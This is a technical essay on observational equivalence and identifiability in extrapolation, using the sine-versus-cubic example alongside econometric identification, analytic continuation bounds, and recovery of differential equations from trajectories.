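# Observational equivalence in extrapolation tests: models that fit the training range and fail beyond it

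## Two functions that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

Two models are observationally equivalent when they make the same predictions for everything anyone has observed. They can still disagree on kinds of input that the data did not include. This problem arises wherever people fit functions to measurements, in economics and physics as much as in machine learning. It limits what we can infer from a good fit about the mechanism, meaning the rule or process that generated the outputs.

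One example is the sine function and the cubic polynomial x − x³/6. The polynomial is the first two terms of the sine's Taylor series, which writes the sine as an infinite sum of powers of x. Near zero the remaining terms are very small, so the two functions are almost equal there.

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47943 | 0.47917 | 0.00026 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.008 |
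| 2 | 0.909 | 0.667 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −1.500 | 1.64 |
| 6 | −0.279 | −30.000 | 29.7 |

The largest term missing from the cubic is x⁵/120, so at first the gap grows roughly as the fifth power of x. Doubling x from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the gap by about 31. Further out, the sine stays between −1 and 1 while the cubic falls without limit.

Suppose a student measures the sine at inputs between −1 and 1, with an instrument whose typical error is 0.1. The sine and the cubic both run through the middle of the scattered points, and the plot gives no reason to prefer either. Fitting the cubic to the data, instead of taking its coefficients from the Taylor series, makes the two curves even harder to tell apart. With the best coefficients, the largest gap between them on this range shrinks from 0.008 to about 0.0005, but the cubic still gives roughly −28 at x = 6.

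### The terms, applied to the sine and the cubic

The *training range* is the set of inputs the fitted data came from, here the interval from −1 to 1. *Extrapolation* means predicting at inputs outside it, such as x = 2 or x = 6, and *interpolation* means predicting at new inputs inside it, such as x = 0.37. *Noise* is the random error in the recorded outputs. The student's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about twelve times the largest gap between the two functions in the training range, at x = 1.

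*Observational equivalence* can be exact or approximate. A function that equals sin x between −1 and 1 and then goes flat, staying at 0.84 to the right and −0.84 to the left, is exactly equivalent to the sine over the training range, because no measurement there, however precise, can tell them apart. The cubic is only approximately equivalent to the sine, since it differs by an amount too small for the student to detect through the noise. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate the root-mean-square difference between two functions over the training inputs, and count the functions as equivalent within a tolerance if the difference does not exceed it. For the sine and the cubic, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the difference is 0.0025. Over −3 to 3 it is 0.51, five times the student's noise. Whether two formulas are equivalent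 therefore depends on the range and the noise level.

A *rival function* is a wrong function that is observationally equivalent to the true one on the training range. When a sine and a cubic both fit the data, the rival is whichever one did not generate them. *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (2026) uses a related term, "impostor", where two candidate formulas have nearly the same error on the training data but very different accuracy outside the training range.

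A function or parameter is *identifiable* if ideal data of a given kind would determine it uniquely within a stated class of candidates. Suppose the ideal data are noise-free values at every point from −1 to 1. If the only candidates are the sine and the cubic, the sine is identifiable, because the data would show the gap of 0.008 between them at x = 1. If the candidates also include the flattened sine, the sine is no longer identifiable, because the two functions match throughout this range. Whether the sine is identifiable therefore depends on both the class of candidates and the kind of data.

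Aguilar and colleagues use the word only for the continuation of a process beyond the training range. Researchers who look for equations for physical systems also use the term practical identifiability, which concerns the data actually available. In *Verifier-Guided Model Discovery for Physical Dynamical Systems with Pretrained Symbolic Transformers* (2026), an extra check improves practical identifiability when it eliminates at least one candidate that had matched the observations and leaves an acceptable one. The student's case shows why the distinction is needed. The choice between the sine and the cubic is identifiable in principle, but in practice the student would need far more data or a much better instrument to make it.

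### Where the vocabulary comes from

Economists worked out most of these terms while trying to estimate supply and demand. In *Identification* (2008), Dufour and Hsiao name Working and Wright, who wrote between 1915 and 1928, as the first economists to raise the issue. In *A general theory of identification* (2020), Basse and Bojinov credit Tjalling Koopmans with coining "identifiability" in 1949.

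Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, begins with a market in which an economist observes only the price p and the quantity q in each period. Suppose, for example, that demand follows q = −p and supply follows q = p, each with an added constant and random shifts. Koopmans imagines a prankster who adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the sum as the demand equation. The sum is q = −p/3, also with a constant and random shifts. It slopes downward, as a demand curve should, and every price and quantity that satisfies the true equations also satisfies it, so more observations of the same market can never show that it is the wrong equation.

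Adding an assumption does help. Suppose that rainfall affects supply and has no direct effect on demand. Any mixture that includes the supply equation now brings rainfall into the supposed demand equation, where the model does not allow it, so the demand equation becomes identifiable (provided that rainfall does affect supply). This conclusion depends on the assumption being true. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, warned researchers against choosing a model because it makes the quantity they care about identifiable. The student could do that by allowing only sine waves as candidates. The data would then determine one answer, but it would be worthless at x = 6 if the true function were not a sine wave.

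Koopmans's definition of observational equivalence is stricter than the one used here. It requires two structures to generate the same distribution of outcomes for *all possible* values of the variables determined outside the system, such as rainfall. The sine and the cubic are not equivalent by that standard, because one could in principle observe that they differ at x = 6. They are equivalent only on the training range, and this weaker equivalence is what matters for extrapolation.

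Koopmans explained why it matters which of two equivalent models is right. Knowing the distribution of the observed variables is enough for prediction as long as the underlying structure stays the same, but not when the structure changes, for instance through a new tax. The economist Thomas Sargent made the same point about monetary policy in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975). Sargent's *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* gives two equations for national output. One makes output depend on past changes in the money supply, the other only on the part of those changes that people had not expected. Under a single, unchanging policy rule, both equations leave exactly the same residuals, so they fit equally well. But if the first equation still holds when the rule changes, a central bank can steady output by reacting to past conditions,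 whereas if the second still holds, one predictable rule works as well as another. A change of policy here corresponds to moving to x = 6 in the sine example.

Sargent remarks that philosophers had known of the problem long before econometricians named it. They call it underdetermination of theory by evidence and usually trace it to the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a curve-fitting version, in which infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each further point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many. The entry adds that little follows from this for science at large, because testing a theory is rarely a matter of drawing curves through points. That caution has much less force for learned functions, which are fitted to points in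 just this way. A common reply to the sceptic, that a merely possible rival is no reason for doubt until someone produces one, is also weaker here, because the cubic is already a known rival to the sine.

### Overfitting, a narrow training range, and permanent equivalence

People often use "overfitting" for any of several faults that may make a model fit well and then predict badly. Strictly, overfitting means that the model has fitted the noise. If the student takes ten measurements and draws a polynomial of degree nine through every one, the curve wiggles to follow errors that will not recur. Because the fault comes from a flexible model fitting one particular set of errors, retraining it on the same data from a new random start may not reveal the problem. *Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery* (2026) reports that 100 independently trained models converged on practically the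 same solution, including the oscillations, which it attributes to the particular noise in the training data.

The cubic fails because the training range is too narrow to tell good fits apart, not because it followed the noise. It is smooth, has two terms, and lies within 0.008 of the true function everywhere in that range. The solution is to measure outside the range. At x = 3 the two functions differ by more than sixteen times the noise, so one measurement there would be enough to distinguish them.

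Sometimes two models agree on every possible observation, so no further measurement can distinguish them. Suppose the student writes the law as y = ab sin x, where a is the strength of a source and b is the sensitivity of the detector. Setting a = 2 and b = 0.5 gives the same output at every x as setting both to 1, so only the product ab is identifiable. In the standard example in philosophy, from Bas van Fraassen, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

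In an argument discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin object that what counts as observable changes with instruments and background knowledge, so a judgment of equivalence holds only for a given state of science. Their objection applies to the student's case, since someone can find b by taking the detector out and calibrating it separately. But this requires a new kind of observation, because b can't be found from more pairs of x and y, inside or outside the training range.

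The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test set, data that the modeller keeps out of the fit and uses only for scoring. It normally comes from the same range as the training data, so it catches overfitting but misses the other two faults. The student's noise has a variance of 0.01, so even the true sine has a mean squared error of about 0.01 on new measurements. The degree-nine curve has zero error on its ten training points, but if the student measures again at the same inputs, its expected error is 0.02, because the old noise, now built into the curve, adds to the new. The cubic's expected error on held-out points between −1 and 1 is 0.010006, against 0.010000 for the sine, a difference that only a vast test set could detect. The flattened sine scores exactly the same as the true sine on any test set from this range, whatever its size. The two settings of a and b also score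 the same as each other, by construction.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) write in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a held-out test guarantees average performance on future data from the training distribution. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Assessing performance outside the training distribution requires an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses inputs from a different range or distribution. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) observes that training error by definition does not determine performance on such inputs, since the modeller computes it from data inside the training domain.

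### What symbolic regression and neural networks produce

Symbolic regression takes a table of inputs and outputs and searches for an explicit formula. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) describes the aim as a formula that is accurate and compact. The search tries combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, and adjusts the constants in them, so the modeller does not have to choose the form beforehand, as they would when fitting a straight line. Given the student's data, it might return sin x, x − 0.16x³, or another formula of similar accuracy. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is a related but more restricted method that builds differential equations from a few terms on a fixed list, which may well include both x³ and sin x.

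Whether the cubic counts as a failure depends on what the formula is for. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, separates ordinary regression, where the user wants accurate predictions within a well-defined domain, from equation discovery, where the model must also extrapolate. An engineer who only needs values between −1 and 1 loses nothing by using the cubic.

A neural network is also a function from inputs to outputs, but nobody can usefully read it as a formula. It passes the input through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed curve to the result. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs come close to the data. The network that Aguilar and colleagues train on the sine has five hidden layers of 256 units, or about 264,000 adjustable numbers, for a function of one variable.

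Both a formula and a network give an answer at x = 6, and neither answer indicates that the input lies outside the training range. With a formula, however, one can tell how the predictions will behave before making any new measurement. A cubic term means that they will diverge, and a sine means that they will repeat. With a network, one usually has to run it at x = 6 to find out what it predicts there.

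## When values on an interval fix a function outside it

Perfect data between −1 and 1 fix a function's value at x = 6 exactly if the class of candidate functions is strict enough, but leave it completely open if the class is loose enough. Noise greatly weakens the result for strict classes, because a tiny uncertainty inside the training range can correspond to a huge one outside it.

### Perfect data

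Suppose the student knows the function's exact value at every point from −1 to 1. If any continuous function is allowed, the flattened sine is only one of many alternatives that match those values exactly, because a straight line from x = 1 could take the curve to any height at x = 6.

Requiring a function to be smooth doesn't fix its values outside the interval. For example, a function can equal sin x up to x = 1 and sin x + 10e^(−1/(x−1)²) beyond it. This function is smooth because all derivatives of the extra term approach zero at x = 1. At x = 6 it equals 9.3, whereas sin x equals −0.28, and replacing the 10 with a suitable number gives any other value there.

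If a function is known to be a polynomial of degree at most n, its exact values at any n + 1 different points determine it everywhere. For example, exact values at four different points determine a cubic. If two polynomials of degree at most n agreed at all n + 1 points, their difference would also have degree at most n but would have at least n + 1 zeros, which is possible only if the difference is zero everywhere.

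This requires knowing the degree. Suppose the student assumes a cubic and takes exact values of the sine at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. Exactly one cubic passes through these points, and it gives −27.8 at x = 6. A fifth exact value at x = 0.25 would reveal the mistake, because the cubic is off by about 0.0004 there, but a measurement with a typical error of 0.1 would not.

Analytic functions are a much larger class than polynomials, but exact data on an interval still determine them. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series around that point. Sines, exponentials, polynomials and most formulas that scientists write down are analytic wherever they don't blow up. If two functions are analytic on the same connected domain and agree on a set of points that crowd arbitrarily close to some point in it, then by the identity theorem they agree on the whole domain. Any interval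 is such a set, however short, so exact values of the sine between 0 and 0.001 determine its value at x = 6.

To see why, call the difference between the two functions d, and let c be the point where the agreements crowd together. If the Taylor series of d around c had any non-zero coefficient, the first such term would dominate close to c, and d could not be zero at other points nearby. But d is zero at points as close to c as one likes. All the coefficients must therefore be zero, so d vanishes in a neighbourhood of c, and repeating the argument from point to point extends this to the whole domain. (Whether the data also fix a differential equation that produced the function is a separate question.)

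The theorem excludes the flattened sine, which has a kink at x = 1, and the smooth function with the extra term, which is not analytic there. But using the theorem requires knowing that the true function is analytic all the way from the training range to x = 6. For example, a law that holds for water below freezing may not hold above the melting point.

The theorem also needs infinitely many data points, and real data sets are finite. *A note on analytic continuation to Minkowski space* (2026) discusses this problem for physicists who calculate a function at a few points and want it elsewhere. From data points a₁, …, a_k, none of them zero, it builds the polynomial

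W(x) = (1 − x/a₁)(1 − x/a₂)…(1 − x/a_k),

which is zero at every data point. One can add any multiple of W to a function that fits the data without changing the fit. For the student's four points, W(x) = (1 − x²)(1 − 4x²). This stays between −0.57 and 1 in the training range and reaches 5,005 at x = 6. Adding just 0.001 times W to the sine leaves all four measurements unchanged and moves the value at x = 6 by about 5.

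Even infinitely many points are not enough if they are spread out. The function sin(10πx) is zero at every multiple of 0.1, so a student who measured only at those multiples, inside and outside the training range, could not distinguish the sine from the sine plus sin(10πx).

### A polynomial rival within any tolerance

Weierstrass proved in 1885 that for any continuous function on a closed interval, and any tolerance, some polynomial stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the interval. So if measurements on the interval have any error, they cannot distinguish the sine from every polynomial. On the range from −1 to 1, the Taylor polynomial of degree nine stays within 0.000000025 of the sine, but it gives 7.0 at x = 6 and about 8,900 at x = 12.

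Weierstrass's theorem also gives models that fail much worse outside the training range. A continuous curve can follow the sine from −1 to 1 and then run in a straight line to a height of 1,000 at x = 6. By the theorem, some polynomial stays within 0.000001 of this curve from −1 to 6. That polynomial is analytic and matches the sine that closely on the training range, but its value at x = 6 is about 1,000. The same construction works for any other height.

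Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves the corresponding theorem for functions of a complex variable. Exact values of an analytic function on a suitable set, such as an interval, determine its values elsewhere, but knowing them only to within some ε > 0, however small, implies "no bounds whatsoever" on the function's value at any point outside the set. Extrapolating from noisy data therefore requires an assumption beyond analyticity, such as a maximum degree or a limit on the function's size.

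### How fast a small error can grow

Suppose first that the true function and the fitted one are both polynomials of degree at most n. Their difference is then also a polynomial of degree at most n. If the absolute value of the difference never exceeds ε between −1 and 1, how large can it be outside that interval?

The Chebyshev polynomials, defined by T_n(cos θ) = cos nθ, oscillate between −1 and 1 on the training range and grow extremely fast outside it. The one of degree three, for example, is T₃(x) = 4x³ − 3x. *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms* (2013) proves that no polynomial of degree n that stays between −1 and 1 on the training range can be larger than T_n at any point outside it. In outline, if a polynomial p did exceed T_n at a point y, one could shrink p until the two were equal at y. The shrunken p would stay strictly between −1 and 1 on the training range,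 while T_n swings between those values n times, so the curves would cross n times there. Counting y, they would cross n + 1 times, which is impossible for two different polynomials of degree n.

The error at x can therefore be as large as ε·T_n(x), but no larger. The table gives the factor by which an error inside the training range can grow.

| Maximum degree | At x = 1.1 | At x = 2 | At x = 6 |
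|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 26 | 846 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 362 | 120,126 |
| 10 | 42 | 262,087 | about 29 billion |

A polynomial of degree ten with an error of at most 0.01 in the training range can have an error of 2,621 at x = 2. At that point, each extra degree multiplies the possible error by nearly four.

These are worst cases. Random noise does average out, but slowly. Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019), in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*, describe a result of Hoel and Levine on predicting a polynomial's value at a point x outside the range. If one takes m measurements with independent errors of standard deviation σ, placed as well as possible for predicting at x, the variance of the predicted value is σ²T_n(x)²/m. The same Chebyshev polynomial appears because, as Bos and colleagues prove, finding the best placement and finding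 the fastest-growing polynomial are equivalent problems.

A single direct measurement at x has variance σ². To estimate a cubic's value at x = 2 with the same variance, the student needs 26² = 676 measurements between −1 and 1. At x = 6, the student needs about 716,000. For a polynomial of degree ten, even x = 2 requires about 69 billion. These figures assume that the true function is a polynomial of the stated degree.

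A narrower class makes the task easier. If the student knows that the law has the form y = A sin(ωx), with only A and ω unknown, they need about 14,400 evenly spread measurements to match one at x = 6, according to a similar large-sample calculation with A = ω = 1. This is about a fiftieth of the number needed for the cubic, but still a lot for a law with two unknowns.

### Analytic functions with a limit on their size

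Few true functions are polynomials of known degree. A weaker assumption is that the function is analytic and bounded in a region of the complex plane around the training range. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, work out how far one can extrapolate under this assumption. Their data are equally spaced measurements between −1 and 1, each wrong by at most ε. The region is an ellipse with foci at −1 and 1, and its size is described by ρ, the sum of the lengths of its semi-axes. Inside the ellipse, the absolute value of the function is at most Q.

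With enough measurements, their method has an error at x of at most

C · Q/(1 − r) · (ε/Q)^α(x), where r = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ and α(x) = −log r / log ρ.

The factor C grows slowly as ε shrinks, like a power of log(1/ε), so the error depends mainly on the exponent α. This exponent equals 1 at the edge of the training range, where the error is proportional to ε. It falls further out and reaches 0 where the ellipse crosses the real axis, at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2. If α is one half, data accurate to sixteen digits give a prediction accurate to about eight.

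Demanet and Townsend use the function 1/(1 + x²) as an example. It is smooth at every real x but infinite at the imaginary points i and −i. The ellipse can't extend past these points, so ρ = 1 + √2 and the limit is x = √2, about 1.41. The table lists ε^α for this function, first for an error near the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic and then for an error of 0.01.

| x | True value | α | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | ε = 0.01 |
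|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00000001 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.00002 | 0.26 |
| 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.52 |
| 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

The factors involving Q and r make the bound larger than these figures. So with laboratory-quality data, the guarantee is poor at x = 1.1 and useless by x = 1.3, where the possible error exceeds the value itself.

The method behind the formula is to fit a polynomial by ordinary least squares. A higher degree reduces the polynomial's approximation error but magnifies the measurement error, and the best degree balances the two. For a function with the same ρ and with Q = 1, the best degree is five when the data are accurate to 0.01, and taking more than about 110 measurements does not improve the guarantee.

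No method can do better in general. Demanet and Townsend prove this by constructing a function that never exceeds ε in the training range and then grows at the rate in the formula. No method can distinguish it from the zero function using the data, so any prediction must be wrong for one of the two by at least half their difference. The proof relies on observational equivalence and applies to any procedure that uses the same data and assumptions, whether it fits a polynomial, a formula or a neural network. A method can still do better on particular functions if it builds in an assumption that is true of them.

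More data stop helping when each measurement may be wrong by up to ε in any pattern, as with a badly calibrated instrument. When the errors are independent and random, Demanet and Townsend find that averaging N measurements shrinks the effect of the noise in proportion to 1/√N. But the error at a fixed point outside the range goes to zero only if the degree of the polynomial keeps rising, and the number of measurements must grow exponentially with the degree.

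The loss of accuracy also depends strongly on the shape of the region. Trefethen compares two cases. In the first, a function is known on a disk of radius 1 and is known to be bounded on a larger disk of radius R. Accuracy falls off gently, and half of the digits remain at radius √R. In the second, the function is known at one end of a long strip of half-width 1 and is bounded only in that strip. The number of accurate digits then shrinks exponentially along the strip. Getting three digits at a distance of 2π, one full wavelength of the sine, requires starting with 45,000.

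This problem comes up in simulations of quantum systems with many particles. *Analysis of the Ill-Conditioning of the Discrete Inverse Laplace transform* (2026) describes a case where the simulation gives a function on part of the real line, but the classical formula for the quantity of interest needs the function's values on a vertical line in the complex plane. The paper notes that exact data would fix those values, but calls this uniqueness "highly unstable".

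Trefethen also explains why continuation often works better in practice than these theorems suggest. Functions in applications are usually analytic everywhere except at a few isolated points, which is much more than the strip result assumes. Ratios of polynomials can approximate many such functions well, including their infinities. *Applications of AAA rational approximation* (2025) reports experiments with AAA, an algorithm that fits these ratios automatically. Given an oscillating function on the range from −10 to 0, accurate to 13 digits, AAA typically continues it correctly for about one wavelength. With about twice as many digits, the continuation is correct for about two, and further experiments show that this distance grows roughly linearly with the number of digits. The paper calls this a rule of thumb and leaves open how general it is. Alex Cohen proved a theorem that contradicted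 one attempt to make the rule precise.

The sine is among the easier cases, because it has no infinities anywhere in the complex plane. *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (2018) studies functions of this kind under a limit on how fast they grow, and finds no fixed boundary like the one at 1.41. Extrapolation can reach any distance if the error is small enough, but that means a very small error. If the AAA rule held down to two digits, which the experiments did not test, an error of 0.01 would allow extrapolation over about a sixth of a wavelength, or one unit of x.

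### How many measurements separate the sine from a cubic

Often the question is only whether the data can rule out one particular rival. For the sine and the cubic, one can calculate how many measurements that takes. Suppose the student now has a better instrument, with noise σ = 0.01, and spreads N measurements evenly from −a to a. The rival is the best-fitting cubic.

Dette and Titoff (2009) explain in *Optimal discrimination designs* that the power of the standard statistical test depends on the smallest mean squared gap the rival model can achieve when its coefficients are free to vary. So the first step is to find that gap.

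The largest term missing from the Taylor cubic is x⁵/120, and adjusting the coefficients lets a cubic imitate part of it. What remains of x⁵ after the best least-squares fit is a⁵ · (8/63) · P₅(x/a), where P₅(x) = (63x⁵ − 70x³ + 15x)/8 is the Legendre polynomial of degree five. The mean of its square between −1 and 1 is 1/11, so to a good approximation

mean squared gap = (a⁵/120 × 8/63)² × 1/11 = a¹⁰/9,823,275.

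The next step is to compare the gap with the noise. If the student adds the missing fifth-degree shape to the fitted cubic, its estimated size will typically differ from zero by √(N × mean squared gap)/σ standard errors. Requiring three standard errors gives

N = 9σ²/(mean squared gap) = 8,841/a¹⁰.

The table compares this estimate with the result of keeping all the later terms of the sine's series.

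| Training range | N from the x⁵ term alone | N from the full series |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 9.3 billion | 9.3 billion |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 9.1 million | 9.2 million |
| −1 to 1 | 8,841 | about 9,550 |
| −2 to 2 | 9 | 12 |

Because the squared gap grows as the tenth power of the range, widening the range fourfold, from ±0.5 to ±2, reduces the number of measurements needed by a factor of about a million. The smallest figures are rough, since the cubic has four adjustable coefficients and a handful of points can't cover the range evenly. With the student's original noise of 0.1, every figure is a hundred times larger, so ruling out the cubic on the range from −1 to 1 would take about 955,000 measurements.

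Other improvements help much less. Dette and Titoff show that the best design finds the rival with the smallest maximum gap from the true function and measures only where that gap is largest. For the sine and the cubic, this means at most six locations and reduces the number of measurements needed from 9.1 million to 3.4 million. Making the instrument ten times more precise reduces the number a hundredfold, but so does widening the range from ±0.5 to ±0.79.

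The figure of nine million is also optimistic, because it is correct only if the errors are independent and average to zero. On the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the typical gap is about 0.00001, a thousandth of the noise. A curve in the instrument's response of as little as one part in a hundred thousand could create or hide a gap of that size, and no number of repetitions would reveal the error. On the range from −2 to 2, the typical gap is close to 0.009, nearly as large as the noise in a single measurement, so a small calibration error hardly matters.

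Widening the range therefore helps far more than adding points, though it eliminates rivals only one at a time. A dozen measurements between −2 and 2 rule out every cubic, but ruling out every polynomial of degree five on that range takes about 19,000. If the student widens the range again, to ±3.5, about a dozen measurements rule out degree five, but ruling out degree seven takes about 5,900.

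## When trajectories fix the equations that produced them

Unlike the student measuring the sine, someone recording a moving system usually can't choose the inputs, because the system passes through only certain states, often a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The recording constrains the equations of motion only at those states.

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it does next, and the *state space* is the set of all possible states. For a weight on a spring, the state consists of the position x and the velocity y, so the state space is a plane. A differential equation assigns a direction and speed of change to every point of the state space, and this assignment is called the *vector field*. A *trajectory* is the path the state follows from a given starting point.

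A pendulum's trajectory may cover too few angles, or too few speeds at each angle, to identify the equation that produced it. In suitable units, the pendulum's angle θ obeys θ″ = −sin θ. If released at rest from 1 radian (57 degrees), it stays between −1 and 1, where replacing sin θ with θ − θ³/6 changes the force by at most 0.008. If released at rest from 2.6 radians, the real pendulum swings back, but the cubic equation pushes it outward and the angle grows without limit. A wider swing would expose this error, but any one swing passes each angle at a single speed, in either direction, so it can't show what would happen at the same angle and a different speed.

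### Two systems that share a circle

Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When Is a System Discoverable from Data?*, compare two systems:

- the linear system, x′ = y, y′ = −x, which describes a weight on an ideal spring;
- the cubic system, x′ = y(x² + y²), y′ = −x(x² + y²).

Both systems, when started at (1, 0), move clockwise around the circle of radius 1 and are at (cos t, −sin t) at time t. On that circle x² + y² = 1, so the extra factor has no effect and the two vector fields are identical. A longer recording would not distinguish the systems, because it would only retrace the circle.

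At radius r, the linear system turns at an angular speed of 1 and the cubic system at r².

| | Linear system | Cubic system |
|---|---|---|
| Angular speed at radius 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Angular speed at radius 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Speed along the circle at radius 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Time for one turn at radius 2 | 6.28 | 1.57 |

Other rivals differ more drastically. Consider

x′ = y + x(x² + y² − 1), y′ = −x + y(x² + y² − 1).

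The added terms vanish on the unit circle, so the recording there is again the same. But a trajectory starting at radius 2 now goes to infinity within 0.15 units of time. If the added terms have the opposite sign, every trajectory except the one resting at the centre approaches the unit circle instead. So we can't even tell from the recording whether the cycle is stable.

A second recording, at radius 2, would rule out all of these rivals but leave others. Adding any multiple of (x² + y² − 1)(x² + y² − 4) to either equation of the linear system doesn't change its motion on the two circles, because the product is zero there, just as the polynomial W was zero at every data point.

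### A criterion for uniqueness

All these vector fields are polynomials and therefore analytic, but the identity theorem doesn't determine a unique one, because a non-zero analytic function of two variables can vanish on a whole curve, as x² + y² − 1 does on the unit circle.

*Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) gives a general criterion for whether data fix an equation. Suppose that an equation F fits the data, and that sums and differences of candidates are also candidates. Then the data fix F if and only if zero is the only candidate that vanishes at every state in the data. If another candidate G also fits, then F − G is a non-zero candidate that vanishes at those states. Conversely, if some non-zero candidate H vanishes at those states, then F + H fits as well as F.

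What this requires depends on the class of candidates:

| Candidates | When exact data fix the equation |
|---|---|
| Linear | The state variables are linearly independent on the data |
| Polynomial | No non-zero polynomial vanishes on the data |
| Analytic | No non-zero analytic function vanishes on the data |
| Continuous | The data come arbitrarily close to every point of the state space |

The unit circle meets the condition for linear candidates, because no fixed multiple of x equals y everywhere on the circle, but it fails the other three conditions. The problem is much milder with a single state variable, since any trajectory that moves at all covers an interval, which is enough to determine an analytic equation.

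The criterion also applies to wave equations, such as the Korteweg–De Vries equation, u_t = −6uu_x − u_xxx, which Scholl and colleagues discuss. Subscripts denote derivatives. The equation describes waves in shallow water. One of its solutions is a single hump of height c/2 that travels at speed c without changing shape. But any shape that travels unchanged at speed c also satisfies the simpler equation u_t = −cu_x, so we can't distinguish the two equations from a recording of one hump. We could do so by comparing humps of different heights, because a hump twice as tall travels twice as fast under the Korteweg–De Vries equation, whereas all waves travel at the same speed under the simpler one.

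Even a linear system x′ = Ax can't always be identified from one exact trajectory. Earlier work proved that one such trajectory determines almost every linear system, but Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2026), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, point out that this result assumes A has hardly any zeros. In networks of genes or people, most pairs don't interact, so most entries of A are zero.

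Casolo and colleagues calculate how often such a system is impossible to identify from any single trajectory. If there are ten variables and each matrix entry is independently zero with probability 0.8, the chance is at least 29%. If that probability is 0.9, the chance is at least 91%. A common cause is that two of the variables never change. If they stay at 2 and 3, for example, a recording shows only their combined effect on a third variable, and many pairs of coefficients give the same total. The estimation methods that Casolo and colleagues tried could reproduce a trajectory closely and still return the wrong matrix.

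*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) describes the general pattern for linear systems. All systems consistent with an experiment agree on the subspace that the experiment makes visible but can differ arbitrarily outside it.

### Why chaotic trajectories are more informative

In a chaotic system, trajectories that start close together separate, and some trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every state in the region where the chaos occurs. The second property makes the data informative. Shumaylov and colleagues call a system discoverable from a single trajectory if at least one of its trajectories fixes the vector field within a given class.

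A system that is chaotic on its whole state space is discoverable among continuous functions, because one of its trajectories comes arbitrarily close to every state, and two continuous functions that agree on such a trajectory agree everywhere. As a partial converse, any system that is discoverable in this sense must have such a trajectory.

Neither proof uses the separation of nearby trajectories. A point moving steadily around the surface of a doughnut can also come arbitrarily close to every point of the surface if the ratio of its two rotation speeds is irrational, even though its motion is regular. The paper's subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*, is therefore stronger than the theorem.

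Few systems visit their whole state space, and many chaotic ones settle on an attractor that may occupy a small part of it. A system with d state variables that is chaotic on an attractor is discoverable among analytic functions if the attractor's Hausdorff dimension, which need not be a whole number, is greater than d − 1. This condition works because the zeros of a non-zero analytic function have dimension at most d − 1. In three-dimensional space, the zeros can fill a surface, but they can't contain an attractor of dimension greater than two.

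The main application is the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection and a standard example of chaos. Numerical estimates put the dimension of its attractor at about 2.06, just above the required 2. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that the dimension exceeds 2 by combining a theorem that this holds for a geometric model of the flow with Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz equations behave like this model. For several other systems, such as Rössler's, with an estimated dimension of 2.01, they have only numerical evidence.

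A trajectory of the Lorenz system doesn't determine its equations uniquely among continuous functions, because the attractor leaves most of the space unvisited and continuous vector fields that agree on the attractor can differ elsewhere. This matters for neural models of dynamical systems, many of which are continuous but not analytic.

Chaos isn't necessary for analytic discoverability either. Shumaylov and colleagues give the example of a damped oscillator, whose state spirals towards a resting point at the centre. Every straight line through the centre crosses the spiral infinitely often, and the crossings accumulate at the centre. By the identity theorem, an analytic function that is zero on the spiral must be zero along each of these lines, and therefore everywhere.

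With exact data, even a short piece of such a trajectory would be enough. The solution of an analytic equation is an analytic function of time, so an analytic rival that matches the vector field along a short piece matches it along the whole trajectory. In practice, noise soon hides the inner turns. If the spiral starts at a radius of 1 and shrinks by 47% with each turn, noise of 0.01 hides everything after about seven turns.

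### Conserved quantities

A *first integral* is a function of the state that stays constant along every trajectory, such as the energy of a frictionless system. For the linear system above, x² + y² is a first integral and equals twice the energy.

Shumaylov and colleagues prove that an analytic vector field with a non-constant analytic first integral is never discoverable among analytic functions. The proof generalises the circle example. If the first integral G has the value c on a trajectory, then G − c vanishes there, so adding any multiple of it to the equations changes nothing along that trajectory. For several trajectories, the same argument works with the product of the differences G − c, one for each trajectory.

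This rules out many textbook systems, including the double pendulum, which the paper presents as a success. An early illustration describes it as chaotic and its equations as easier to discover than those of a simple pendulum. Without friction, a double pendulum conserves energy, so each trajectory stays on a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional state space. In a later note, Shumaylov and colleagues accept that it isn't chaotic on the full space.

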